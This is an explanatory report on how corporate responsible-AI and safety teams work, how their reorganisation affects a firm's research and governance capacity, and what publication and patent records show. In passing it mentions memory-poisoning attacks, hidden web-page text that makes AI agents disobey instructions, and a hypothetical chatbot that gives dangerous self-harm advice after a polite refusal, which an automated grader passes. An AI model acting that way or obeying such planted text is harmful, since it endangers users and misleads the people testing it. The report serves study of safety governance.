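# How responsible-AI and safety teams affect a firm's research and governance capacity

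## What responsible-AI and safety teams do inside a firm

Many companies that build AI systems employ people to study the harm those systems might do and to influence what the company builds and releases. Their teams are often called responsible-AI teams or safety teams. A responsible-AI team studies and reduces the social harms of a firm's AI systems, such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse. A safety team studies and reduces dangerous behaviour or severe misuse of advanced AI models, including catastrophic risks such as help with making a biological weapon. Firms use both names loosely, and may also call the same work "AI ethics", "alignment", "preparedness" or "trust and safety".

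Responsible-AI jobs are fairly new. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, collected 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people in such jobs. They sorted the jobs into seven occupations: technical researcher, data scientist, engineer, policy analyst, manager, director, and researcher in law, philosophy or social science. Technical researchers were the largest group, with 24 advertisements, while policy analysts and directors had four each. The sample covers English-language posts in North America and Europe and predates the release of ChatGPT, so the proportions have probably shifted since. Earlier research the paper cites found that often only large technology companies can afford such staff, while smaller ones hire consultants or rely on public guidance.

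### Four kinds of work

Responsible-AI and safety teams have four functions: research on harms and risks, testing of models before release, policy and review, and engineering of safeguards. Press reports often call all of this "safety work", but a firm can lose one function and keep the rest.

Researchers study what could go wrong with a kind of system and how to detect it. Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, for example, studies whether tests of generative AI measure what testers think they measure. According to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the group found serious gaps in common ways of scoring attacks on a model and in using one AI system to grade another's answers. These gaps could lead firms to draw unreliable conclusions about safety. Such research produces findings or methods but does not determine whether a particular product goes on sale.

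Testers look for failures in one model or product, usually before a scheduled release. Some run standard sets of questions, called benchmarks. Others form a red team, a group that attacks the system as a hostile user would. Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before.

Policy and review staff write the rules about who must approve what, and they run the approvals. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI does this work. A product team must submit a project there if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office handled more than 450 of these "Sensitive Use" cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and over the same period the company put nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features through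 a broader pre-release review. These figures don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product. At OpenAI, program managers do some of this work. An advertisement for one such job lists tracking safety reviews and tables of risks as part of the launch process.

Safeguard engineers build barriers between known risks and users. These include classifiers that detect and block forbidden content, limits on which tools an AI agent may use, and systems that monitor a model after release. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* describes a team that turns safety ideas into working platforms for measuring risk and enforcing safeguards.

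A single risk may involve all four functions. Some AI assistants now store facts about a user between conversations, and Microsoft revised its policies on this kind of memory after a workshop with several stakeholder groups. Its red team developed expertise in attacks that plant false information in the memory. The Office of Responsible AI started a program in 2025 to advise teams on such features before any formal policy covers them, and the company's security rules for developers now call for memory safeguards. This is Microsoft's own account, so it is better evidence of how the company divides the work than of the results.

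Other firms divide these jobs differently. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) includes a small study of four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. A program manager owned the red-teaming protocols and reported to leadership on their condition. A research scientist chose the areas of concern, and a red team then wrote large sets of test prompts for them. A risk and compliance lead judged systems against internal policy and graded the severity of failures. In other cases, one team may hold several functions. Another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, lists the tasks of the company's Preparedness team as measuring what frontier models can do, mitigating extreme threats, and coordination. Closing a team like that disrupts both testing and safeguards, whereas closing a pure research group leaves the approval process in place.

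### Two kinds of team

Responsible-AI teams and safety teams draw on two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, which both took shape from the mid-2010s (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026). AI safety began with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. AI ethics formed around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, with particular attention to the people AI systems affect. Its two main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

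*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from those two conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, many of them from the websites of research labs. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any recourse against an automated decision appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and errors on unfamiliar data appeared almost only in the safety papers. 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to sort papers by how far they engaged with the other field, checked a subset by hand, and classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Their first agreement with the model was only moderate, and it rose after they looked at the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the exact percentage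 is less reliable than the general pattern. The study also covers what researchers publish, which is only a rough guide to what a team inside a company does.

Staff backgrounds differ along similar lines, though less clearly. Safety work leans towards machine learning. OpenAI, for example, advertised for a technical lead in safety research to work on training from human feedback and on robustness, and to put new methods into the company's core model training. Responsible-AI staff have more mixed backgrounds. For most of the technical research posts that Rismani and Moon examined, employers sought a doctorate in computer science or a related field. Most of the managers they interviewed had finished their studies in subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy, and had learned about AI ethics by reading and taking part in the research community.

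Safety teams usually sit in or near the research organisation that trains the models, because they need access to models before anyone else sees them. Responsible-AI staff are more often near policy, legal, trust-and-safety or product groups, though there are many exceptions to this pattern. In 2024 Google split its responsible-AI staff between the two locations. It announced in *Building for our AI future* that the teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and that it had moved other responsibility teams into central Trust and Safety.

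Responsible-AI and safety work overlap so much that a team's name is a poor guide to what it does. Google's "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users but also did typical safety work, testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields address how models reach their answers, the quality of benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. Rismani and Moon's category of technical researcher covered fairness and privacy alongside safety and alignment. Anyone judging what a reorganisation has changed will therefore learn more from the subjects a team covered and the functions it performed than from its name.

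### Research capacity and governance capacity

Research capacity is a firm's ability to produce safety-relevant knowledge and to understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere, the second of which management scholars call absorptive capacity. Governance capacity is a firm's ability to turn knowledge of a risk into a binding decision, such as a fix, a delay or a refusal to release. Research and testing contribute mainly to research capacity, and review mainly to governance capacity. Safeguard engineering depends on both, since engineers need to understand the flaw and someone has to give them time to fix it.

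A firm can have research capacity but almost no governance capacity. Suppose a firm sells a chatbot to pharmacies, and its three researchers discover that when a parent asks in Portuguese about a child's medicine, the chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose. They can reproduce the error, they know which training data caused it, and they send a clear report to the product manager. No rule requires the manager to respond. The launch is nine days away and the manager has other problems, so the chatbot ships with the flaw.

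After a newspaper runs the story, the firm creates a review board with stop authority, the formal power to block or delay a release. By then the three researchers have taken jobs elsewhere. For the next version, a contractor sends the board a test report showing that the chatbot answered 990 of 1,000 dosage questions correctly. None of the questions were in Portuguese, but the board members, who are lawyers and sales executives, don't think to ask about that or about whether the ten errors all concerned children. They approve the release, though they would have had no better grounds for refusing it. The firm now has governance capacity, at least on paper, but no longer employs the people who could have explained the test results to the board.

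Real firms are more complicated. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), based on interviews and design sessions with 90 specialists, lists 24 dimensions of a firm's responsible-AI work in three groups: organisational foundations, teams' approach, and responsible-AI practices. It also finds that the organisational factors depend on one another. This fits the pharmacy case, in which hiring better researchers would not have helped in the first year, nor would a stronger board in the second.

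Microsoft shows how governance capacity can involve several levels of a company. Its president and chief technology officer lead its Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly and consists of corporate vice-presidents from across the business. Below them, division-level leaders put policy changes into effect, and "champions" inside product groups help with daily implementation. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk in an advanced model that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Keeping that commitment takes research capacity to recognise the risk and judge that the available safeguards fall short, and governance capacity to ensure that someone with the power to halt a profitable project accepts that judgement.

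### What "disbanded" can mean

When a newspaper reports that a company has disbanded a safety or responsible-AI team, one or more of at least six things may have happened. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what the public usually learns.

| Fate of the team | What changes inside the firm | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | People leave and take their knowledge with them | Often the departures, from the firm or from former staff; less often what each person did |
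| Reassignment of the whole group | The group stays together but takes on other work or joins another division | The new division, if the firm announces it or staff leak it; rarely the new daily work |
| Dispersal across teams | The same people work under separate managers, without a common agenda | The end of the team's name; not how much of the old work continues |
| Change of reporting line | A different executive hears the team's findings and sets its priorities | The executive's title; not whether warnings still reach a decision |
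| Loss of budget or computing power | The team survives but runs fewer or smaller studies | Almost nothing, unless someone inside speaks |
| Departure of the leader | The team may stay whole but loses its best-connected advocate | The departure itself; the reasons only if the leader gives them |

Layoffs are the plainest of the six and the easiest to confirm, and readers tend to assume them, sometimes wrongly, when they see the word "disbanded". In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the two sides agreed on much of the arrangement: senior staff within existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the team's leader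 had moved to a new brief. In the terms of the table, this was dispersal plus the loss of a leader. The two sides disagreed about whether to call that "disbanded", and someone who read only the headline would have learned little about who still did the work.

Several of these changes often happen in the same week, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. If the safety staff's warnings had carried less weight that autumn, the public record would not have shown whether the leader's departure or the new structure was the cause.

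DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google decided to move its responsibility team of roughly 90 people, as a group, from DeepMind to the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some of them feared that they would lose contact with the developers of Gemini, Google's main model, and so would no longer know which questions to study. A few asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products. The move had not yet taken place, so both the fears and Google's claim were predictions.

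Money and computing power are the hardest to track from outside the firm. A team needs many processors to test large models, and a firm can cut that allowance without changing any job titles. Someone who reads that Google's team has changed divisions cannot easily check whether it can still run the same tests six months later.

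## How a firm absorbs safety knowledge from outside

Much of what a safety or responsible-AI team needs to know comes from outside its firm, from universities, government institutes, competitors and independent researchers. A good deal of that work is free to read, but a firm may still need its own researchers to make use of it. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) makes the best-known argument for this, that industrial firms carry out research and development (R&D) partly to make discoveries and partly to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. If this is right, a firm that stops doing research also loses some of its ability to use research done elsewhere.

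Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, understand it and use it depends largely on what its people already know about the subject. Their argument rests on the psychological claim that people retain new information by linking it to concepts they already hold. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. People need long practice on related problems, rather than brief exposure, before the skill carries over to new ones.

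A firm probably needs safety expertise of its own to recognize which outside safety findings matter to its products. Suppose a university group publishes a method for making AI agents disobey their instructions by hiding text in a web page. An engineer who has spent a year attacking agents could probably tell within an hour whether the firm's product was exposed. A colleague who builds billing software could read the same paper and follow most of it, but still not know whether the product was at risk.

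### The model and a worked example

In symbols, the knowledge a firm gains over some period is

**z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)**

where:

- z is the total addition to the firm's knowledge
- M is the firm's own research
- ΣMⱼ is the research of all its competitors added together
- θ (theta) is the share of competitors' research that leaks out, for instance through papers or departing staff, and lies between 0 and 1
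- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as work by universities and government laboratories
- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can take in and use, and also lies between 0 and 1.

Because γ rises with M, a firm's own research both produces findings and makes the firm better able to use other people's findings.

An invented example illustrates how large the second effect can be. Competitors have done 120 units of safety research, half of which leaks out, and universities and government institutes add another 40, so 100 units of outside knowledge are available. A firm whose safety team has M = 10 and γ = 0.3 gains 10 units from its own work and 30 from outside, for a total of 40. If the firm cuts the team to M = 2 and γ falls to 0.05, it gains 2 units from its own work and 5 from outside, for a total of 7.

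Of the 33 units lost, 8 are the firm's own research and 25 are outside knowledge that is still available but that the firm no longer absorbs. If absorbing outside knowledge took no effort, γ would have stayed at 0.3 and the firm would have kept 32 units after the cut. A manager who counted only the team's own reports and papers would expect to lose 8 units, about a quarter of the actual loss.

The figures are arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to them. If γ were 0.2 after the cut, the firm would keep 22 units. The theory predicts that γ falls when a firm does less research, but not by how much.

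Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own research to add most to its absorptive capacity where outside knowledge is hard to learn because it is complex, moves quickly, builds on earlier findings, is hard to write down, or was produced without the firm's needs in mind. In-house research adds nothing to that capacity where anyone can use the knowledge without special training. Research on the behaviour of advanced AI models has most of the features that make learning hard. A ready-made filter for abusive text has fewer of them, and Cohen and Levinthal expected innovations built into equipment to spread faster than those that demand expertise from the user. A firm with no safety researchers can therefore probably install a filter, but it will have more trouble judging whether the filter suits its own users.

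Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, restated the part of the equation about competitors in different symbols. They objected that it makes the share of outside research a firm absorbs depend only on the firm's own research, regardless of how much outside research there is. This is a weakness in a fast-growing field, because the ten-unit team in the example would still absorb 30% if the outside literature grew from 100 units to 400, with no extra staff to read it.

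Leahy and Neary also discuss an alternative from the economists Kamien and Zang. Usable outside research is y = (1 − δ)x^δ X^(1−δ), where x is the firm's own research, X is its competitors' research and δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the difficulty of absorbing it. With δ at 0.5, four times as much outside research gives the firm only twice as much that it can use, so the share it absorbs falls by half. This seems closer to the position of a real safety team, which could absorb a smaller share of the literature as the literature grows, even if the team stays the same size.

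A firm's actions also affect the supply of outside knowledge. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examines how firms gain when outsiders build on their published research. This follow-on work gives the firm's scientists new ideas to use, and it helps the firm keep scientists who value an intellectual challenge by making the job more attractive to them. A safety team that publishes may similarly draw university researchers towards its firm's problems, and their work is easier for the team to absorb because it builds on research the team already understands.

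### Gatekeepers and their colleagues

In practice, a few people do most of the searching for outside knowledge, although the equation treats the firm as a single learner. When outside experts know things that most of a firm's employees don't, some employees tend to become gatekeepers, who follow outside research and translate it for colleagues. For example, a safety researcher acts as a gatekeeper by reading new papers on attacks every week and telling the product engineers which ones matter.

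Even with a good gatekeeper, the people who receive the information need some knowledge of their own. Cohen and Levinthal stress that a group must share language and background with its gatekeeper, and that it may need a fairly high level of background where specialisms differ greatly. The review board in the invented pharmacy case lacked that background, so a test report twice as long would not have helped its members.

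Too much overlap in knowledge is also a problem. People who share one specialist language communicate easily but may stop learning from anyone else, and at the extreme they reject ideas because they came from outside. Cohen and Levinthal suggest this may explain Katz and Allen's earlier finding that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer their members have worked together. On their account, partial overlap is best, with enough common knowledge for people to understand each other and enough difference that they don't all notice the same things. Absorptive capacity also includes knowing who else in the firm has a particular expertise or could use a new piece of information.

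In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, a central team of gatekeepers can follow a field closely and spare everyone else the effort. But when a technology changes quickly and nobody can predict which part of the firm will need a given finding, they think a central gatekeeper may be a poor link to the outside, and they prefer to expose a fairly broad range of people to new research. This could be a reason to spread safety staff across product teams, but only if those staff still have time to follow outside research and their new colleagues know enough to understand them.

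Cohen and Levinthal thought hiring consultants, recruiting new staff and acquiring other companies were of limited use when the knowledge had to fit into the firm's other activities. Much of the knowledge needed is specific to the firm, such as its routines, its past decisions and the quirks of its products, and people learn it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research by Lee and Allen which found long delays before new technical staff were fully integrated, particularly those working on products and processes. They also quote a 1977 defence of keeping Bell Labs inside the telephone company AT&T, on the grounds that its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the company's own problems. An outside testing firm may know more about attacks on AI models than anyone at the developer, but not know that the developer's customer-service product runs on an older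 version of the model with different safeguards.

Gatekeepers also need contact with other researchers, and conferences are a main place to get it. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of absorptive capacity to responsible AI and recommend that firms do such research and present it at leading conferences. They rely on work by Baruffaldi and Poege, which suggests that firms must take an active part in conferences to learn effectively from other researchers. This fits the theory well, because a person with research to present has a reason to attend, gets questions from people working on the same problem, and knows enough to ask useful questions in return.

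*An Assessment of Australia's Absorptive Capacity* (2013) used a survey with more than 1,400 firm observations and found that absorptive capacity was closely related to keeping valuable staff, sending staff to conferences and other outside events, and having a sophisticated system for managing knowledge. These are associations, and firms that are already good at learning may be more willing to pay for travel. Still, the findings suggest that a travel ban or a restriction on publishing could reduce what a safety team absorbs even if its headcount stays the same.

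### One safety finding in four steps

In 2002, Zahra and George divided absorptive capacity into four steps: acquisition, assimilation, transformation and exploitation. Pedota (2026) explains in *Minds and machines* that the first two make up a firm's potential absorptive capacity and the last two its realised capacity. The distinction is useful because a firm can be good at acquiring and assimilating knowledge but poor at transforming and exploiting it.

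Microsoft's finding about the gaps in AI grading is an example of outside safety knowledge for a hypothetical firm that sells a tutoring chatbot to schools. Before each release, the firm asks the chatbot several thousand difficult questions, and an AI grader marks each answer safe or unsafe.

*Acquisition* means finding the research and recognizing its value. Someone at the tutoring firm has to come across the finding and see that it is relevant to the grader. If the firm has no safety staff, the most likely reader is someone in marketing who wants to know what Microsoft is doing and has never heard of the grader.

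*Assimilation* means understanding the outside knowledge. A researcher works out what kinds of mistakes AI graders make and which are likely in this case. Perhaps the grader passes any answer that opens with a polite refusal, even when the chatbot then gives the dangerous advice. Without a specialist, the engineers may hear only that "AI graders can be unreliable", which they already suspected and can't act on.

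*Transformation* means combining the new knowledge with what the firm already knows. The researcher pulls 500 old answers about self-harm from the firm's test records, has two people mark them again, and finds that the grader passed 40 answers that both people failed. This step requires someone who knows the finding and also where the records are, which questions are sensitive and how the grader was set up. A consultant could do the marking but might never learn that the old answers existed.

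*Exploitation* means putting the result to use. The firm changes its release procedure so that people mark every answer on self-harm, which adds two weeks. The researcher can recommend this change, but someone with authority over the release must agree to it. The 40 answers may sit unused in a spreadsheet if the researcher has left by then, or if no manager has to respond to the recommendation.

In practice, the four steps are less orderly. Pedota reports Todorova and Durisin's objection that assimilation and transformation don't have to follow one another, and that absorbing knowledge can change how employees think as well as what they know. The tutoring firm's engineers might understand the weakness in their grader only after marking the old answers themselves, and might then start to doubt other automatic tests they had trusted for years. The four steps are still a useful guide to what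 a reorganisation harms. Losing the people who read outside research affects acquisition and assimilation first, while moving a team away from the product developers affects transformation and exploitation but not the team's reading.

### Lockout

In their 1990 paper, Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that stops investing in absorptive capacity in a fast-moving field may never again take in new knowledge from that field, however valuable the knowledge becomes. They call this lockout and give two reasons for it. First, people who no longer follow a field can't recognize signs that it has become more important, so the firm doesn't update its view of the field. Second, each round of learning builds on the last, so returning costs more the longer the firm stays away.

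The two reasons reinforce each other. By the time a firm realises it has missed something, catching up may cost more than it seems to be worth. This can happen even if its managers make reasonable decisions each year given what they know, because a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge the value of having more.

More outside research doesn't necessarily help a firm that can't absorb it. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, applied the same logic to countries that lag behind in technology, and concluded that when absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not increase the private incentive to build that capacity. If the same holds for firms, an AI company that can't use the existing safety literature gains little from more of it and has little reason to hire people to read it.

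A related argument is that expertise affects how a firm sets its goals. Firms with a lot of expertise tend to base their goals on what they see is possible in the field, so they look for opportunities before anything goes wrong, while firms with little expertise tend to react to poor results, such as falling profits. In safety work, the equivalent of a poor result is an incident, and a reactive firm would learn about a weakness when a customer, a journalist or an attacker found it.

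Incidents also limit lockout. A firm that has stopped following research on chatbots and medical advice will still learn of the problem if a patient is harmed and sues. Lockout is more plausible for harms that build up slowly, that users can't trace to the product, or that have not happened yet. Waiting for an incident is hardly a reasonable way to learn about catastrophic risks.

The effect of a cut also depends on who remains. Absorptive capacity is specific to a field, and most AI developers keep many machine-learning researchers even when they close a safety team. Those researchers have much of the background needed to read a paper on training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but much less of the background needed to read a study of how a hiring tool affects disabled applicants. The theory therefore implies that closing a responsible-AI team with backgrounds in law or social science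 would damage absorptive capacity more, per person lost, than closing a technical safety team. None of the work described here has tested this on AI firms. The original theory also did not address how quickly knowledge fades after people leave, or whether AI systems can stand in for them.

### Evidence for the theory, and how researchers measure it

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe absorption directly, so they tested for its effect on how much R&D firms do. If R&D builds the ability to learn from outsiders as well as producing findings, firms should increase their R&D more in response to useful outside knowledge when that knowledge is hard to absorb. If R&D only produced findings, that difficulty should make little difference to how much R&D they do.

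Cohen and Levinthal's data covered 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms, with R&D spending from 1975 to 1977. R&D managers had rated how relevant various sciences were to progress in their industry. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science, such as physics, is harder for a firm to use than applied science, such as metallurgy, because researchers produce it with less regard to a firm's needs. They estimated a coefficient of 0.189 for the relevance of basic sciences and −0.080 for applied ones, so R&D was more positively associated with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. The coefficients for outside sources of knowledge also largely followed the ranking they predicted. Universities, which produce the least tailored knowledge, had the largest coefficient, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers.

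Computer science was an exception. They had classed it as an applied science, yet its coefficient was similar to those of some basic sciences, and they suggested that its rapid progress made it harder to keep up with. Computer science is the part of the 1970s data closest to modern AI, so this result suggests that in-house research matters more in AI than the label "applied" would imply. The test shows only that firms spend as if research helped them to learn, not how much they learned.

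Leahy and Neary list several later studies that came closer, including research by Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen on industries in thirteen OECD countries and Cockburn and Henderson's case study of pharmaceutical firms. They find Wakelin's study the most persuasive. Wakelin used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators and another to measure the R&D that spilled over to them, and found that the innovators' exports responded more to the spillovers.

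*Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) reports a result that fits less easily with the idea that a firm's own R&D helps it absorb outside knowledge. In an economy that was catching up with richer ones, established firms that did R&D seemed to gain only from knowledge within their own industry, while those that did no R&D gained from knowledge both inside and outside theirs. The paper's explanation is that the second group must have built absorptive capacity in some other way. That may be true, since Cohen and Levinthal mention manufacturing experience and technical training as alternatives to R&D. But if a study infers absorptive capacity from the same gains that capacity is supposed to explain, no result could count against the theory.

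Critics have questioned the concept of absorptive capacity for years. Pedota cites Lane, Koka and Pathak among those who find it opaque and "reified", meaning that researchers treat an abstraction as a thing they can count. The criticism is strongest when researchers measure absorptive capacity by R&D spending alone, because spending shows how much a firm paid for research but not whether anyone understood or used the outside work.

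For AI firms, R&D spending could be a misleading measure of absorptive capacity. Suppose a developer doubles its total R&D budget to train larger models and halves its safety team in the same year. Its absorptive capacity has risen by the spending measure, but its ability to understand safety research has probably fallen. Even the safety budget alone would be only a rough guide, because much of it may go to computing power.

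A more detailed scheme by Song and colleagues, which Pedota also describes, separates the effort a firm puts into searching for outside knowledge, the knowledge it already has, and the channels through which its people share knowledge internally. For a safety team, this would mean asking how many people still follow outside research, what they know, and which product teams they talk to. Outsiders can sometimes answer the first question from conference programmes and publications, but usually only staff can answer the third.

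### When using the knowledge delays a product

The theory of absorptive capacity may not fully apply to safety. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about commercial innovation, and their definition of absorptive capacity includes applying knowledge "to commercial ends". Their model assumes that a firm's profits rise with its knowledge. Safety knowledge sometimes fits that assumption. A finding that stops a chatbot from inventing refund policies saves the firm money, and most customers prefer a product that doesn't leak their data. But a safety finding can also show that a product is not ready to sell.

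The part of the theory about recognising and understanding knowledge should still hold despite this difference. It is based on how people learn, and a researcher needs the same background to understand an unwelcome result as a welcome one. The part about applying knowledge is much weaker, because it assumes that a firm wants to use what it has learned.

In another invented case, a firm's researchers read about a flaw in a certain kind of AI assistant and confirm by testing that their own product has it. Fixing it would delay the launch by six weeks and cost the firm $2 million in profit. If the firm launches anyway, it expects to pay $500,000 in refunds and legal claims, while its users can expect to lose $5 million that they will never recover. A firm that considers only its own profit will launch even though it understands the research, and a higher γ would not change that decision.

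A firm that expects the most important safety findings to cost it money has less reason to pay for the research that would let it recognise them. It may prefer not to know, since a written warning from its own staff can be used against it in court. From outside, this would look very much like lockout, in which a firm can't see knowledge that would benefit it. The cause would be different, because this firm avoids the knowledge after guessing roughly what it would find.

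Even for ordinary commercial research, Cohen and Levinthal thought firms were most likely to invest too little when the knowledge lay far from their current work. Because absorptive capacity then doesn't arise as a by-product of normal business, the firm has to give up some current output to build it, and may never think to do so. At the level of countries, Aghion and Jaravel also argue that private investors build less absorptive capacity than society would want, because they don't receive all of its social benefits. Safety knowledge has both disadvantages, and using it often also hurts sales in the short run. Ahmed and colleagues' finding that industry patents rarely cite responsible-AI research is consistent with this, although patents are a limited guide to what a firm knows.

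Evidence that a safety team helps its firm understand outside research therefore doesn't show that the team makes the firm's products safer. Whether that understanding leads to safer products depends partly on who has the authority to act and partly on who pays for the harm. If a court made the firm in the last example bear half of its users' losses as well as its own, launching with the flaw would cost it $3 million. Waiting six weeks would then become the cheaper choice, even though nobody at the firm had learned anything new.

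## What publication and patent records show

Outsiders can count the papers a firm's researchers publish and the research its patents cite, but they can't watch those researchers read a paper or argue with a product manager. Ahmed and colleagues made such a count for responsible AI. The January 2026 version of their paper covers about 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million citations from American patents to scientific papers. It gives good evidence that most firms working on AI publish little or nothing on responsible AI. Its evidence on how firms use such research is weaker, and it can't show what happens when a firm cuts a team.

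### Sorting the papers

Ahmed and colleagues studied 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent. They collected the 679,919 papers, on all subjects, that these firms published in peer-reviewed journals and conferences from 2010 to 2022. For comparison, they also collected about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading American universities.

Researchers don't agree on a definition of responsible AI, so the team trained software on 7,355 example papers to recognise it. Of these, 930 were on responsible AI, mostly from three specialist conferences: FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO, which covers equity and access in algorithms. One model scored each paper's abstract, and another scored its title and the name of the journal or conference. The first score made up 70% of the final score and the second 30%. Papers with a final score above 50% counted as responsible AI.

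The team then checked 500 randomly chosen papers by hand and found that the software had sorted 92.4% of them correctly. This offers limited reassurance because responsible-AI papers are rare. If only 20 of the 500 were on responsible AI, software that missed all 20 but sorted the rest correctly would still be right 96% of the time. The similar results from two other methods are more convincing. One method searched for keywords that experts had suggested, and the other used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the papers. The keyword search tends to count too many papers, since a word like "fairness" also appears in research on sharing WiFi capacity.

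The choice of firms and papers limits the results more than errors in sorting papers do. The study defines responsible AI as research on the ethical and social implications of AI, so a paper on making a language model harder to trick could easily count as conventional AI. The 100 firms with the most AI papers include Chevron, Pfizer and Volvo but not OpenAI or Anthropic. These two developers also publish much of their research on their own websites, and a database of peer-reviewed work leaves that research out. The study therefore describes responsible-AI research across a wide range of companies but provides little evidence about safety teams at the developers of the most advanced models.

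### Which firms publish, and on what

Of the 1,771 firms, 519 had published at least one AI paper. Only about 179 of those (34.5%) had published anything on responsible AI in the thirteen years. The 100 firms with the most AI papers produced about as much conventional AI research as leading universities, but proportionally less responsible-AI research. The gap stayed about the same when Ahmed and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers.

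IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with responsible-AI publication rates comparable to those of elite universities. Some industry work was also influential. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three specialist conferences had an author from industry, and six had only industry authors. Ten of the 50 had an author from Google and nine had one from Microsoft.

Between 2018 and 2022, 33 firms presented work at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO, while more than 250 firms took part in each of ten conventional AI conferences. Much of this difference is due to the size of the conferences. FAccT and AIES published 383 papers each over the five years and EAAMO published 85, whereas the conventional conferences averaged about 6,350. FAccT had roughly nine firms for every 100 papers, compared with about four at a conventional conference with 250 firms, but this ratio overstates firms'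 relative participation at FAccT because the more papers a conference publishes, the more of them come from firms already counted.

The share of papers with at least one industry author is a fairer measure than the number of firms. At the specialist conferences, this share stayed between about 20% and 23% from 2018 to 2022, while at the conventional conferences it rose from 29% to 37%. Firms were less involved in responsible-AI research, and the gap was growing, but it was far smaller than the gap in the number of firms. Ahmed and colleagues also looked for responsible-AI papers at the conventional conferences, in case firms were presenting their work there instead. They found 1,311 such papers, and industry's share of them had barely changed in recent years.

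Firms also wrote about a narrower range of subjects than academics did. The team compared 391 responsible-AI papers written only by firms' employees with 10,408 written only by academics. The firms concentrated on explainability (showing why a model gave a particular answer), privacy and algorithmic fairness, while academics wrote more about human rights, moral questions and effects on society. At the specialist conferences, industry papers covered four of ten topic groups in 2018 and seven in 2022, while academic papers covered eight in 2018 and all ten in 2022. Part of that gap may come from sample size, since a small set of papers usually covers fewer topics than a large one.

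If a firm's publications reflect what its staff know, many firms probably have someone who can assess a new privacy method but nobody who can assess a study of AI and human rights. Publications are an imperfect guide, because a lawyer or policy specialist may follow the literature closely without publishing in it.

### What patents cite

A patent lists earlier work related to the invention, including scientific papers. A firm that uses responsible-AI research in an invention may therefore cite that research in its patent. For example, Ahmed and colleagues describe an IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots that cites several responsible-AI papers, including one from AIES.

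Patents rarely cited responsible-AI papers. Among papers published from 2010 to 2022, patents cited 88 responsible-AI papers and 7,532 conventional AI papers from industry. They cited 396 responsible-AI papers and 15,236 conventional ones from universities.

These totals partly reflect how few responsible-AI papers there were to cite. The share of those papers cited in any patent would be a fairer measure, but the study does not report how many responsible-AI papers the firms published. Two of its other figures give a rough range for that number. The low end is the 391 papers written only by firms' employees, which excludes work done jointly with academics. The high end is the 3,311 papers with an industry author found by the keyword search, which is probably too many. The table applies the same method to universities, and its percentages are calculated from the study's figures.

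| | Industry papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on all subjects | 683,390 | 5,296,547 |
| Papers on all subjects that patents cited | 34,590 (5.1%) | 156,140 (2.9%) |
| Responsible-AI papers that patents cited | 88 | 396 |
| Low count of responsible-AI papers | 391 | 10,408 |
| High count of responsible-AI papers | 3,311 | 30,326 |
| Share of responsible-AI papers that patents cited | 2.7% to 22.5% | 1.3% to 3.8% |

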